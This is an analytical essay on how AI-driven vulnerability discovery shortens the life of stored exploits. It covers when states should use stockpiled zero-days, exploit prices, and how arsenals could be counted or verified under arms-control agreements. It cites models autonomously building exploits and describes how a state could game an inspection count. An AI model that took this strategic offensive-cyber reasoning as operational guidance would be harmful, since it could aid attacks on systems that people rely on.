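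Stealth has the opposite effect on the threshold from persistence. With persistence fixed at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because a holder that can expect to use an exploit again has less reason to save it. AI probably lowers stealth as well as persistence. Google says traces of an attack in preparation were enough for Big Sleep to find the SQLite flaw. If AI makes attacks easier to trace back to a flaw, holders have a reason to wait, which partly offsets the pressure to act early.

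Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real cases, but the tests are weak because the two had to infer stealth and persistence after the event. Stuxnet fits the model well. It relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low, but its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the model, the best choice is to use such a weapon as soon as possible, and the attackers apparently did. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have used its exploits for everyday espionage at moderate stakes because it expected them to expire soon or because it expected careless targets not to notice.

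### The argument for using stored exploits early

*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, suggests that the period after the announcement may be especially dangerous. It reasons that holders who expect Project Glasswing to find and fix the flaws they have stockpiled have only a short time left to use them. The post's author says they lack a substantial background in cybersecurity.

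The argument holds even if the danger to stored exploits is temporary. Suppose a one-off clean-up cuts persistence to 0.4 for a year before it returns to 0.9. The future value at risk from using the exploit this year is 0.9 × 0.2 × 6.52, or 1.17, so the holder should use it on any roll of 2 or more. That threshold is nearly as low as the one for a permanent fall in persistence.

Secrecy can also end very quickly once people know where to look. By October 2026, several groups using an OpenAI model had found a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose firm independently found the flaw the same night it heard from one of the discoverers that something was coming in PHP. Anyone saving an exploit for the flaw would have had little time to use it.

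Even before AI, agencies that buy exploits had reason to use them quickly. In the Council on Foreign Relations essay, Smeets explains that a broker can sell an exploit to one client exclusively or, more cheaply, to several. Clients who share an exploit don't know who the others are or how carefully they will use it, which encourages "use it or lose it" behaviour. Even an exclusive buyer can't be sure that the broker won't resell the exploit or that its developer hasn't offered it to other brokers. Buying from a trusted supplier with repeat customers reduces that risk. AI adds the risk that a vendor will find the flaw first, which gives a buyer with a shared exploit a second reason to expect it not to last.

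The pressure should affect states more than ordinary criminals. A gang that sells stolen card numbers earns about the same from an attack this year as next year, so its best policy is to use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible, whether persistence is high or low. The crime groups that Google caught in May 2026 seem to have behaved this way. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes several prominent groups working together on one flaw, which they planned to use for a mass attack.

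Criminals may be slow to replace their exploits. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, a study based on two million attack signatures, found that attackers who target the whole internet do best by updating their arsenals slowly, adding a few easy exploits at a time. They put off the work of deploying a new attack until they expect it to earn more than their old ones still do. A burst of patches gives these attackers little reason to change while many machines remain unpatched, but AI that turns patches into n-day exploits with little effort removes some of the work they are avoiding.

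If many states had started using stored exploits early, investigators should have seen more zero-day attacks after April 2026. The jump in August would fit that, but chance or better detection could also explain it. According to the forum post, AI's progress was also foreseeable, so agencies that were paying attention might have started using their exploits before the announcement.

### Reasons to keep waiting

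One argument against hurrying to use exploits is that AI may not find the best ones. If defenders' tools mostly find flaws that agencies don't hold, the agencies' exploits will last about as long as before, and agencies have no reason to rush. The public evidence is too indirect to show how much the two sets of flaws overlap, but an agency with the right model can test this privately by running the model on a program and checking whether it finds flaws the agency already holds. The agency could then use its exploits for the flaws the model finds and save the rest.

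The NSA may be able to do this. The CyberWire cites an Axios report that the NSA is using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Neither Anthropic nor the agency has commented, and the report doesn't say that the NSA checks its own exploits this way. A Chinese or Russian service can run the same test with open-weight models, but it would learn only what weaker models can find. It would have to guess what Mythos can find, and a wrong guess could lead it to use exploits early that would have lasted for years.

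Waiting can also be worthwhile if the best opportunities are much more valuable than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev suggest a die with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the other numbers unchanged, the holder of an exploit should wait for a payoff of at least 16 if persistence is 0.9, and at least 4 if it is 0.4. At the lower persistence, the holder acts twice as often but still waits in a third of years. If each payoff is ten times the last, a holder should wait for one of the top two even at a persistence of 0.4, and so do nothing in four years out of six. An agency saving an exploit for a war is probably closer to this case than to an ordinary die.

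The NSA seems to have distinguished between exploits in a similar way. Its FOXACID system, described in the Snowden leaks, automatically matched exploits with targets. Smeets quotes Schneier's explanation that the agency saved its most valuable exploits for the most important targets and used low-value ones against technically sophisticated targets, which were likely to detect them. Both practices follow from the rule above, since an attacker stands to lose more by using an exploit that has high future value or is easy to detect.

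The forum post's third reply is that a holder who expects to get powerful AI will worry less about losing its current stock, and so feel less urgency to use it. That may prevent a rush, but in the model cheap replacements make early use more attractive. If a holder can get an equally good exploit by next year at a cost of k, it loses at most k if the old one stops working. It should then use the exploit whenever the stakes exceed w(P − S)k. With a persistence of 0.9 and a k of 1, this threshold is about 0.4, so the holder should use the exploit at any stakes on the ordinary die. Cheap replacement may therefore lead a holder with good AI to use its exploits more freely, which would raise its turnover even if defenders never found the exploits.

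### Laws that decide where discoveries go

A government that finds a flaw can keep it or report it to the vendor. US agencies make this choice together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is meant to disclose a flaw when repairing it matters more than exploiting it. Disclosure removes an exploit just as a rival's discovery does, so the process itself adds to turnover.

The latest published figures, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, show that the US government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years, presumably flaws that agencies had first chosen to keep. The report lists the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched as "unknown".

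Outsiders cannot work out what share of its flaws the government disclosed in 2023 without knowing how many it kept. If it kept about ten new flaws that year, roughly the upper limit of Healey's estimate for the period after 2014, it disclosed about three quarters of its new finds. But Healey's estimate was already years old by then. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, loopholes in the process let the government withhold some flaws from review, so Congress receives a classified count of the flaws submitted for review and of those that agencies excluded.

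Clary used RAND's figures in 2017 to argue that a government deciding in good faith which flaws to disclose might disclose very few. If others rarely find the same flaws and exploits last for years, keeping a flaw is valuable and carries little risk. AI weakens both parts of that argument, but its effect on the case for disclosure depends on who uses it to find flaws. If a hostile intelligence service is likely to find the same flaw, disclosure protects more people. If the vendor is likely to find it, the government gains less by keeping it, but disclosure also does less good because the vendor would soon have fixed it anyway.

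Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the American process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will find. The process grew out of cases in which the NSA itself wanted to report flaws it considered too dangerous to keep. AI could greatly increase the number of cases, and a committee that must weigh each flaw separately may become as overloaded as the maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports.

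The US government has also launched Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse meant to coordinate how flaws are found and fixed. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. If intelligence agencies can see what the clearinghouse receives, they will know earlier than most other holders which of their exploits will soon stop working.

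Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The ministry therefore learns early of flaws that vendors and independent researchers find, whereas the American process covers flaws that the government itself holds.

If the ministry shares the reports with Chinese intelligence services, the rules will help refill their arsenals, but mostly with exploits that won't last, because the vendor already knows about each flaw and is probably working on a patch. But patches take so long to write and install that an exploit built within a few days could still be useful for several months. As vendors find more flaws with AI, more of these short-lived exploits become possible. A service that relied on them would have a high turnover even if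 its older, secret exploits lasted as long as before.

Private disclosure rules are also getting stricter. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Project Zero will give vendors 60 days before it publishes a flaw, starting in February 2027, and 30 days starting in January 2028, down from the usual 90. The full 60-day reduction matters little to the holder of an exploit that would otherwise last 6.9 years, but it is about a quarter of the life of one that would last eight months. If the vendor misses the deadline, publication also lets others build an exploit before a patch exists.

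### Half-days

Exploit sellers have started to price in the risk that AI will find the same flaws. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) calls an exploit a "half-day" if it is still technically a zero-day but targets software that AI models search heavily. Buyers have to assume it will expire sooner than an ordinary zero-day. A zero-day for Chrome would probably be a half-day, while one for an obscure industrial controller might still be an ordinary zero-day.

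d'Antoine argues that a half-day is as valuable as a zero-day for a brief period, so suppliers and customers both have to move faster. In the old market, a researcher could spend months perfecting an exploit and then look for a buyer. The buyer usually couldn't inspect it before paying, and the longer the sale took, the less useful the exploit was likely to be. With half-days, d'Antoine expects suppliers to automate their work and form teams, and thinks the lone hacker who sells one perfect exploit for a fortune is probably no longer a viable business. Customers would have to decide much earlier in an exploit's life how much risk to accept.

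Using AI to find an exploit may also shorten the exploit's useful life. d'Antoine worries that a supplier's search could reveal the flaw to whoever owns the tool, or that rival customers will end up with the same exploit. A state could avoid the first risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though it would have to settle for a weaker model. Others could still find the same exploit, since they could run that model too.

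Police forces that buy hacking tools may have more trouble adapting than a large intelligence service. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that governments increasingly turn to such tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone. The tools work only while the phone has exploitable flaws. If manufacturers use AI to find and repair those flaws first, the police lose access even though the encryption is no stronger. Police forces that depended on a few suppliers and had no researchers of their own would lose access before a large service did.

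d'Antoine runs Margin Research, an offensive security firm, and gives no figures for how long half-days last or what they sell for. The essay is good evidence of how one supplier sees the market. Its claim that exploits already expire much faster still needs data like the records RAND obtained from BUSBY.

### What exploit prices can show

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that a more intensive search for flaws would make exploits cheaper, because more would be for sale and each would probably expire sooner. If AI were making good exploits plentiful, prices should therefore be falling.

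The highest advertised prices for exploits have risen. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, puts the top offer at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million now. The most expensive item is a chain of exploits that breaks into a modern smartphone without any action by the user. Exploits for Chrome and Safari trade at $3 million. The broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in its 2024 price list.

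Vlcek concludes that AI has made ordinary flaws nearly worthless and the rest more valuable. When everyone searches the same code with the same few models, they all find the same flaws, so none stays exclusive. The remaining flaws are harder to find, and buyers pay more for them. This is compatible with d'Antoine's account, since a market could have many cheap half-days and a few very expensive exploits that AI can't yet find.

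But the prices provide little evidence that AI caused the increase. On Vlcek's figures, the top offer grew by about 19% a year from 2016 to 2019 and has grown by 16 to 20% a year since. Crowdfense's 2024 price list, which came out two years before Mythos Preview, roughly fits the same trend. Phone makers were adding defences throughout this period, so a complete chain needed more exploits and more work, which alone could explain much of the rise.

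Advertised prices are weak evidence for other reasons. They are the most a broker might pay for an exploit that meets all its conditions, and the public rarely learns whether anyone received that amount. A broker can advertise a very high price to attract researchers even if it expects to buy few or no exploits. The top offers also cover only the hardest targets, so they don't show whether exploits for office software or routers, which an arsenal may need in much larger numbers, have become cheaper.

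The people who publish these figures have something to sell. Crowdfense buys exploits to resell to governments, so its price list is partly an advertisement to researchers. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI flaw-finding to defenders, and the article ends by offering readers an audit of their code. High exploit prices support AISLE's case that customers need a tool that finds flaws public models miss. Vlcek also doesn't name the price lists behind the article's figures.

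Even reliable sale prices would be hard to interpret without knowing how long the exploits lasted. A $7 million exploit with a mean life of 6.9 years costs about $1 million per year of access. If the mean life fell to 1.4 years and the price stayed the same, each year of access would cost $5 million, about five times as much. A falling price could mean either that exploits were plentiful or that buyers no longer expected them to last.

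## Does a count of exploits mean more or less when turnover is high?

A count of exploits, like the price of one, is hard to interpret without knowing how long the exploits will last. The count still matters to anyone who wants to compare two arsenals or limit them by treaty. Nuclear agreements rely partly on counts that each side declares and the other checks. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives the difficulty of counting as one reason states have no such agreement for cyber weapons.

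If exploits expire sooner, a count alone becomes a poorer guide to a state's power. But the count becomes a better guide when combined with reliable data on how long exploits last, because it then reflects what the state can make now rather than what it has built up over many years.

### What the number would include

Anyone counting exploits has to decide what one item is. A warhead is one object that its owner can use once. But states can copy exploit code at almost no cost, as Benincasa points out in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (2026), and one exploit may work against thousands of machines, so counting copies would be pointless.

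Counting distinct exploits can also mislead, because many can rely on the same flaw. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports that agents running on two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, built more than 40 distinct exploits for one zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. A single patch would stop all of them from working. Counting the flaws for which a state has a working exploit avoids this overcounting.

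The exploits counted would still differ in usefulness. Borghard and Lonergan note that some cyber weapons work only against particular systems, for which the attacker needs special tools and access. Sixty exploits for software that a rival doesn't run are useless against that rival. Exploits also vary in reliability, and the differences grow when an attack chains several together. A chain of three exploits succeeds 73% of the time if each works 90% of the time, but only one time in eight if each works half the time.

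An exploit's value also depends on what else the holder has. Suppose breaking into an iPhone took a chain of three exploits, one each for the browser, the sandbox and the operating system. If the CIA's fourteen leaked iOS exploits had been split ten, three and one, the agency could have built 30 different chains, but all of them would have relied on the same operating-system exploit. A split of five, five and four would have allowed four chains that shared no exploits.

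Zero-days are also only part of what states use. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. In December 2016 the Russian group Sandworm blacked out parts of Ukraine with the help of a known flaw in Siemens relays, which a count of zero-days would have missed. But including exploits for known flaws (n-days) creates a different problem, because any state with a good model could produce an enormous number of them, as GPT-6 Cyber's 948 Linux exploits suggest.

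### Why fast turnover could make counting pointless

Suppose a state hands over a complete and honest list of its exploits. With RAND's mean life of 6.9 years, about 87% of them would still work a year later. With a mean life of 0.69 years, only about 23% would. The state would then have to issue a new list every five weeks to keep it as current as a yearly list would be with the longer mean life.

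When turnover is high, a list of a state's exploits soon goes out of date, but the total may still be accurate. If the state replaces what it loses, a stock of 69 exploits will still be about 69 a year later, though 53 of them will be new. Rapid expiry therefore makes particular exploits hard to track, but analysts can still compare the sizes of two arsenals.

The case against counting also depends on how quickly a state can rebuild its stock. Borghard and Lonergan ask how anyone could count virtual weapons that a state could keep regenerating and that nobody can destroy, as a treaty can require for missiles. Deleting an exploit achieves little because the people who built it can build it again. Reporting the flaw to the vendor does more, but the state can still look for another flaw. A state that gave up its whole stock would need 4.8 years to regain half of it if exploits lasted 6.9 years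 on average, but less than six months if they lasted 0.69 years. At the shorter life, giving up the stock would reassure a rival only if the two states expected a crisis within those months.

If a state can rebuild that quickly, its power lies mainly in its means of producing exploits, which a count of finished ones leaves out. Benincasa argues more broadly that cyber capabilities are combinations of people, software, infrastructure and organisation that nobody can count the way they would count warheads.

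This last premise is the most convincing of the three, but it doesn't show that counting exploits is pointless. If exploits expire quickly, a count of them can be good evidence of the capacity to produce them, just as the loaves in a bakery are a fair guide to how much it baked that morning.

### Why fast turnover could make a count more useful

In the stock model, a steady stock equals yearly production times mean life, so an inspector who knows the stock and the mean life can divide the stock by the mean life to get yearly production. The two imaginary states below have equal stocks but produce exploits at very different rates.

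| | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits made a year | 10 | 120 |
| Mean life | 6 years | 6 months |
| Exploits in stock | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, more than a year old | 51 | 8 |
| Time to regain half the stock after losing everything | 4.2 years | 4.2 months |

On the day of the count, A and B could be equally dangerous. But if both lost all their exploits at the start of a war, six months later A would have about five and B would have 38. Someone who knew only that each had 60 exploits could not predict this difference.

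B's count closely follows its current production, while A's mostly reflects work from earlier years, so someone who also knew the lifetimes would learn more from B's count. If both had stopped producing exploits a year ago, A would still have 51 and B would have eight. If each had instead halved its production a year ago, A's stock would have fallen to 55 and B's to 34.

Short exploit lives could also make a declaration easier to check. An inspector who sees a working exploit learns the flaw it uses, so an ordinary inspection ruins the exploit. States could instead give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each exploit, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody could guess the contents, and reveal the exploit only after the flaw became public. Within a year, B could reveal up to 52 of its 60 exploits, and A only nine. The inspector could then confirm that those exploits had been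 real, but not that the list had been complete.

B would also lose less by revealing an exploit early. B expects to lose it within months anyway and makes another every three days, while A would give up several years of use and need more than a month to make a replacement.

### When lifetimes are secret or vary

All of this requires the inspector to know how long the exploits last. An inspector who wrongly applied A's six-year life to B would conclude that B made 10 exploits a year, not 120. Even an inspector who knew that B's exploits lasted between three months and a year could only narrow B's output to between 60 and 240 a year.

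A state has good reason to keep secret how long its exploits last, since a rival could use that information to estimate its production and how soon it needs to use the exploits it has. The state may not know either, because past losses are a poor guide to how long a new exploit will last when AI tools improve every few months.

The best-known public estimate of an arsenal is Healey's figure of dozens for the American stock, in which he had only moderate confidence. That figure doesn't show how quickly the stock turned over, and accounts differ on how many flaws the government was adding by 2016. IBTimes UK, reporting on a talk Healey gave that summer, put the rate in single digits a year, while Smeets quotes a figure of "probably dozens". If the stock was a steady 50, nine additions a year would imply that a flaw lasted 5.6 years on average, and 36 would imply 1.4 years.

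An inspector who knows how long exploits last can still make a separate error by averaging lifetimes that differ by target. Suppose a third state has 30 exploits for desktop software that last six months on average, and 30 for routers that last six years. To maintain this stock, it must make 60 desktop exploits and five router exploits a year, or 65 in all. An inspector who averaged the two lifetimes would get 3.25 years and estimate production at about 18 a year. If this state lost all its exploits, it would have about 30 again after a year, but only five of them would be for routers.

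The remedy is to give a separate exploit count and lifetime for each kind of target. States would probably find that harder to accept than a single total, because a rival could use the breakdown to decide where to look for attacks.

Short lives also make a count easier to fake. If B stopped building exploits for four months before an inspection, its stock would drop to about 31. Four months after B started again, its stock would be back to 45. The same pause would reduce A's stock only to 57. B could also keep some of the flaws its AI tools find as bug reports and build the exploits only when it needs them. Those flaws wouldn't count as exploits in the inspection, yet B might need only hours to turn some of them into working exploits. Counting every bug report would close this loophole but would also add many flaws that nobody can exploit.

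A count of exploits on its own becomes less useful as turnover rises. It becomes more useful only if the inspector also knows how long exploits last against each kind of target and can rule out a pause in production.

### Measuring the workshop

Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* divides a state's cyber power into five elements: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. Smeets considers people the most important, including the linguists, lawyers and strategists who support an operation as well as the bug hunters. Infrastructure includes the servers that control an attack, databases of possible targets, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training and testing. According to a review from American University, good organisation brings resources and knowledge together, while bad organisation can blur the line between military action and espionage.

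Exploits probably turn over faster than the rest of these elements, except for the servers and domain names that attackers usually discard after a failed operation. A trained team or a map of a rival's networks can stay useful while exploits are replaced. A state that lost all its exploits would therefore still have most of what it needs to attack again. Exploits are also of limited use on their own, since a state that was given 60 of them might not know how to use them.

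An inspector could therefore try to measure a state's capacity directly. Each measure requires access that would also give away other secrets:

| Measure | What an inspector would have to see | What else the inspector would learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of exploits | Every stored exploit, with evidence that no others exist | The flaws themselves |
| Production rate | A full year's records of exploits built and bought | Suppliers, methods and targets |
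| Time to replace a lost capability | A timed attempt on an agreed system | A new flaw, and how the team works |
| Skilled staff | Personnel and contractor records | Who works for the intelligence services |
| Access to models | AI companies' customer records, and any models the state runs itself | Which agencies use AI, and for what |
| Computing power | Chip inventories, usage logs and the work the chips do | Military bottlenecks and commercial secrets |

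A count of exploits, combined with their lifetimes, would indirectly reveal the production rate. Inspectors who measured that rate directly wouldn't need to know the lifetimes, but they could still miss exploits developed in secret. Borghard and Lonergan point out that people can develop malicious software almost anywhere, so an inspector would need access to all of a government's networks. Spying on those networks instead could backfire. A satellite can photograph a missile silo without touching it, but a state that finds an intruder in its network can't tell whether the intruder is checking a treaty or preparing an attack.

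A government can tell its own legislature how many flaws it adds each year. Congress receives classified counts that let its intelligence committees estimate this number for the US government, but they would also need to know how long the flaws last to estimate the total stock. The public is supposed to get a shorter report every year but, according to Zero Day, has received only the one for 2023.

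A military planner may care more about how long it would take to replace a particular capability. If one exploit in twenty suits a certain target, A would wait two years on average for a new one and B two months. An inspector could test this by giving a state's team a fully patched system and timing how long the team takes to break in. But the team could work slowly on purpose, so the test can prove only that the state is at least as fast as the result.

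### Counting hackers, models and chips

Borghard and Lonergan think technical skill may be easier to measure than weapons, though in quality rather than quantity. They doubt that a treaty could limit it, partly because governments don't employ everyone who has it. AI is now weakening the link between the size of a team and what it can build. Heelan argues that states should prepare for their output to soon depend on how many tokens their models can process, not on how many hackers they employ.

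The argument is strongest for building exploits. An agent can try thousands of approaches on its own copy of a program, and an automatic test can show when one works. In the QuickJS experiment, the hardest task was to write a file to disk despite several modern defences. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours, in a run that cost about $50. QuickJS is much simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, but newer models have built exploits for those too.

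Moving through a rival's network differs from making exploits because one mistake can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan thinks the experiment provides less information about such work. Mythos Preview has since completed a simulated network attack, but nobody was defending the network. The number of experienced operators may therefore still indicate how many operations a state can run, even as it becomes a poor measure of how many exploits the state can make. Heelan suggests watching whether companies manage to sell AI agents that run live computer systems on their own, since a single mistake there can also be impossible to undo.

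It is easier to find out whether a group has access to a capable model than whether it has skill, at least when a company controls the model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how the restricted release of Mythos Preview sidelined European allies, and how at least one group gained access through a vendor without permission. A list of approved users would miss that group, as well as anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

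Chips are harder to hide than software, so several proposals for AI agreements rely on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. Such a system might slow the arrival of models better at finding flaws. It would do little to limit exploit building with existing models, which needs so little computing that a state's total computing power barely limits its arsenal. At the roughly $1,500 per exploit that GPT-5.5 cost in ExploitGym with defences on, B's 120 exploits would cost $180,000 a year. Finding the flaws costs extra, but even a hundred times that amount would be $18 million, far less than the cost of a large AI data centre.

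An inspector would have to see what the chips were doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines this problem for an agreement under which the US and China would declare large training runs. To check a run, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The monitor could also learn which sites do national-security work and how quickly the country can mobilise its computers. States that fear such leaks restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Training runs are at least large and visible, whereas a few agents looking for flaws in a browser would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary programming work.

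In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a category error to apply count-and-cap methods to AI, in a section that they say Claude largely wrote. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. This is a strong objection to measuring how a state uses its models, but it is weaker against measuring chips, because Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on AI hardware. Those controls work only if governments can find out where the chips go, and the paper cites smuggling cases to show how badly governments do this now.

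### Agreements that need no count

Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, designed a system that would reduce stockpiles without revealing their size. Each state lists every flaw it holds, identifying each by the affected product, the type of mistake and the faulty function. The states' computers then jointly compare the lists without revealing them. Each state learns only which of its own flaws at least one other state also holds, not which state holds them. It can then consider reporting those flaws to the vendor, since an exploit may not work against a rival that also has it. To hide the size of its stockpile, every state pads its list to an agreed length with random dummy entries.

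Short lifetimes wouldn't be much of a problem for such a system. Reinhold and colleagues estimate that comparing up to 1,000 flaws from each of five states would take about 49 minutes, so the states could run the comparison every week. But the system would miss a match if two experts described the same flaw differently. A state could also leave out its best exploits, or use AI to find flaws that a rival might hold and enter them as its own to see which ones match.

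Other proposals would limit how states use their exploits. Fei (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, wants the US and China to agree not to use AI-enabled worms against civilian systems. These worms spread by themselves and change their methods as they go. Fei's example of the danger is NotPetya, a worm Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. It reached at least 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries, including Russia, and caused over $10 billion in damage. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports that Helene Pleil and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, also favour rules on use.

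Enforcing such a rule would require evidence of who carried out an attack, which states often dispute, but not access to anyone's stock of exploits. Fast turnover does make the rule harder to obey, because a state that holds back an exploit with a mean life of six months has only about a 14% chance of still having it a year later.

Benincasa would focus on disclosure, mostly through each country's own laws and institutions. In 2015, United Nations members endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one on handling flaws responsibly. But that norm sets no deadlines and does not specify which flaws a state may keep for spying or war.

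Disclosure rules would take effect faster when turnover is high. If A and B each began reporting half of the flaws they find, both stocks would eventually settle at 30, but after one year B would be down to 34 and A only to 55. Vendors could confirm how many reports they had received, but outsiders would have to trust each state's count of the flaws it had found.
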